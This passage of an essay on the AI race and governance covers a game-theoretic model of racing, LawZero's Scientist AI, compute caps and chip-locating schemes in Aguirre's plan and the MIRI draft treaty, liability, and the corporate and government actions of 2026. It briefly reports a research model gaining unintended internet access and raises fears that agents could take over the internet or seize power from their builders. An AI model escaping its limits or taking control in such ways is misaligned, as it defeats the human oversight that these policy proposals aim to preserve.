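Fear of losing control may not stop a race. If both companies put the danger at 30%, neither wants to be the only one building agents, but A will build them if it expects B to. A would hold back regardless of B only if it put the danger from a single racer above 40%. For both to hold back, both have to be afraid, because if B puts the danger at 5%, B races, and then so does A. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, describing an attitude much like A's. Coxon said that colleagues there had accepted that the race was happening and were trying to make their own part of it as safe as they could.

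The expected penalty of 4 could come from a fine of 8 with a 50% chance of detection. A rival's response can also serve as the penalty, since B's payoff falls from 7 to 2 if A sees B racing and starts racing too. But this deters B only if A notices before B's lead is too big to close.

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to finish first, and found that the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A company that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to skimp. Inspectors should therefore probably report whether a company has followed the rules, but not how capable its models are.

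The model leaves out growth. If agents doubled the market to 20 units, which RAND's growth gap makes plausible, two racing companies would get 7 units each, more than the 5 they get from holding back. They would then not want an agreement to hold back, even if everyone kept it. But the payoffs include only the companies' own losses from a catastrophe, and a government would also have to count everyone else's.

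### Whether a safe design could keep up

LawZero's best hope of changing the race is to make safe systems nearly as good as agents, but it has very little money for this by the industry's standards. The grant it announced in September is worth up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million. Anthropic's revenue was US$17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing of 2 November. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the full value of the grant in slightly more than a day. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing about US$895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 4,000 times the grant.

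Bengio thinks this is enough for a proof of concept. He told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI can reuse the network designs, raw data and most of the training methods behind current models, but with a different training objective and changes to how the data is presented. A full-scale version should therefore cost about as much to train as any other leading model. LawZero would start with models of under 10 billion parameters and compare each with an open model of the same size, trained on the same data. Good results might persuade companies or governments to pay the billions needed for a full-scale version.

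The training run itself could plausibly cost about the same, but somebody also has to sort an enormous amount of text into facts and communication acts, and a company that switched would have to replace models it had already paid for. It may also be difficult to show that the new method doesn't reduce capability. LawZero's researchers found that most open-weight models score worse on standard tests after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. So if a model's score fell after LawZero retrained it, the new method might not be the cause.

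Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because it would reason in explicit steps that others can check. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if it were. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies are too busy competing to look into it. Wiblin suggested that a company falling behind might have more reason to gamble on it, which Bengio found plausible.

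A more serious objection is that the Scientist AI will arrive too late. In September 2026 Amodei feared that agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and LawZero was only then securing the computing power for large experiments. Bengio says the work won't take a decade, but it could still take several years. He also writes that LawZero lacks time and people. Its guardrail for existing agents could help sooner. For the full system to arrive in time, somebody will probably have to slow the development of agents.

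### Limits on computing

Inspectors can't measure generality or autonomy very precisely, so the main proposals start by limiting computing, measured in operations (the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs). Aguirre's essay contains one detailed plan, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out another, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

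| | Aguirre's plan | The draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
| Lighter duties for training | Reporting above 10²⁵ | Approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Running a model | Banned above 10²⁰ operations a second, reported above 10¹⁸ | Existing models can keep running on monitored chips |
| Chips | Built-in locks that need regular permission to keep working | No more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites |
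| Research | Bans only on intrinsically dangerous work, such as AI that improves itself | Bans on work that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify |
| Narrow systems | Ordinary liability and lighter regulation | Exemptions for safe, specific uses such as self-driving cars |

The treaty's ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training it again. Aguirre set his cap above anything that existed in March 2025 because in his plan the cap only has to stop superintelligence, while liability and licensing would cover less powerful systems.

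Both plans depend on chips being scarce and hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips. Aguirre would have each chip answer coded messages to prove where it is. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. The chip would also need a licence that runs out after a set amount of computation, so a regulator could stop a model by refusing to renew the licence. Aguirre thinks today's chips have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues trust remote checks less, because they say owners could get around them on chips whose location nobody knows. They would have intelligence agencies find existing chips and give inspectors physical access to them.

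The limit of 16 chips looks strict, since 16 chips cost only about $500,000. Sixteen H100s would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the treaty's ban threshold, based on Aguirre's rough figure of 10¹⁸ operations a second for 1,000 H100s.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, too few for its training to be monitored. Ordinary home computers would eventually be enough. The treaty therefore restricts research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, and would check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. Monitoring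 staff at large companies this way seems feasible, but it would be much harder to monitor a talented student with a new idea.

### Liability

Aguirre would also hold developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could claim the full amount from any company responsible and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a dangerous training run to stop.

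A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used less than a tenth of the computing caps. This would push companies towards tools without banning agents. It would also make developers that race bear some of the public's losses.

Liability works best for medium-sized disasters. No company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks, and proposes it mainly because a legislature can pass a liability law faster than it can set up a licensing agency.

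### Hard cases for the rules

Suppose a company trains a large model with 8 × 10²⁶ operations and then uses its outputs to train a small one with 10²⁴. A rule that counted only the small model's own training would classify it as harmless. Aguirre adds the two figures, which puts the small model slightly above 8 × 10²⁶ operations, too many for the exemption based on computing. The principle is sensible, but an inspector can't tell from a model's weights whether it was trained on another model's outputs. A developer could secretly train on answers from a foreign company's chatbot, and proving it would take records that the developer has a strong reason to hide. The chips Aguirre proposes could produce signed records of the code and data used in training, but only for developers who use them.

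A general model sold as a medical tool is easier to classify. Aguirre counts a system as narrow only if its developers designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, however it is labeled. Microsoft's MAI-DxO would fail this test because it runs on general models, and Thomson would fail because it writes code as well as legal analysis. A model that developers had pruned down to medicine might pass if testers found it incompetent in other subjects. The treaty's exemption for specific uses would need a similar test, or developers could claim a specific use for any model. A system that passed could still be dangerous, and Aguirre says that an expert virology model should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive.

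The hardest case is a model that becomes an agent after its release. Aguirre's definition covers this by requiring a passive system to have very little ability to act alone "even under modest modification". But a short scaffold can turn almost any capable general model into an agent, so a strict regulator would count hardly any of them as passive. LawZero's Predictor might not count as passive either, and it might not qualify as provably safe, since LawZero's theorem doesn't cover agents built from it. If a lenient regulator ignored scaffolds, companies could call their agents chatbots and leave customers to add the scaffold. Joint liability would partly address this, because a victim could sue the model's developer as well as whoever added the scaffold.

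Open-weight models make the problem worse. Aguirre would not exempt them, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any guardrail they can. Under that assumption, a developer could publish small or truly narrow models but probably not the most capable general ones.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

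*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

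Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, and improvements found in that time can go into the delayed model. So a pause can be expensive for a company and still do little for safety if the work it stops wasn't limiting the speed of progress.

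Waiting before using a new model to build the next one has a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The forecasters expect that, if Anthropic kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the requirement started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

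These episodes are some evidence that companies in a race will sometimes give something up. But neither company gave up building general agents, and each decided for itself when to resume. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but no outsider can currently check or enforce that promise.

### What governments did

The US government has mostly left restraint to the companies. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,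 Safety Promises*. Outside audits would help even people who want much stricter rules, because no agreement can last unless someone can detect violations.

American policy on open models also leans towards competition. In November, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees had warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and building up American open models to replace them. These steps may well reduce dependence on China, but they would put more powerful models beyond anyone's control.

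China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The export controls wouldn't stop a Chinese company from building a more powerful agent at home. The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to prepare for accidents together. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

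Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. People who think making superintelligence safe will take many years would need a far longer lead. Lifland would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Aguirre's plan also starts with an American pause, which the government could lift if other countries refused to join. In both plans the United States would hold back alone only temporarily, so a Chinese refusal would set it back by months but would not necessarily make it lose the race.

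The draft treaty goes further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country, with sanctions for violators and, if those failed, action to disrupt their projects. The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to it from smaller steps such as sharing information. There is some public support to build on. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports building it.

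### Restraint in other technologies

In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year, which Bengio blames on a race that neither side would leave first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was narrower and more successful. Most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons but could keep nuclear power, with inspectors checking their fuel. This is probably the best precedent for allowing narrow AI while banning general agents, and it shows that a civilian industry can survive alongside a ban.

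Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. Most nuclear power stations need uranium enriched to less than 5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. There is no comparable measure of how general an AI system is, and the same model can be used to help a hospital or attack a bank. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, whereas an AI treaty would require the most from the United States and China, which are ahead in AI.

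The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of rules that nobody can check. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Large AI projects are easier to find than germ laboratories because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, but this advantage will shrink as better algorithms reduce those needs.

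Aguirre's most hopeful example is that armies have chosen not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though it is probably possible. But he admits that the record of stopping great powers from getting a technology they badly want is poor. Cloned soldiers would also take about 18 years to grow up, while AI agents earn billions of dollars now. Aguirre argues that governments misunderstand what they would be getting, because a superhuman general agent would take power away from whoever built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, but it would still need to know that its rivals believed it too.
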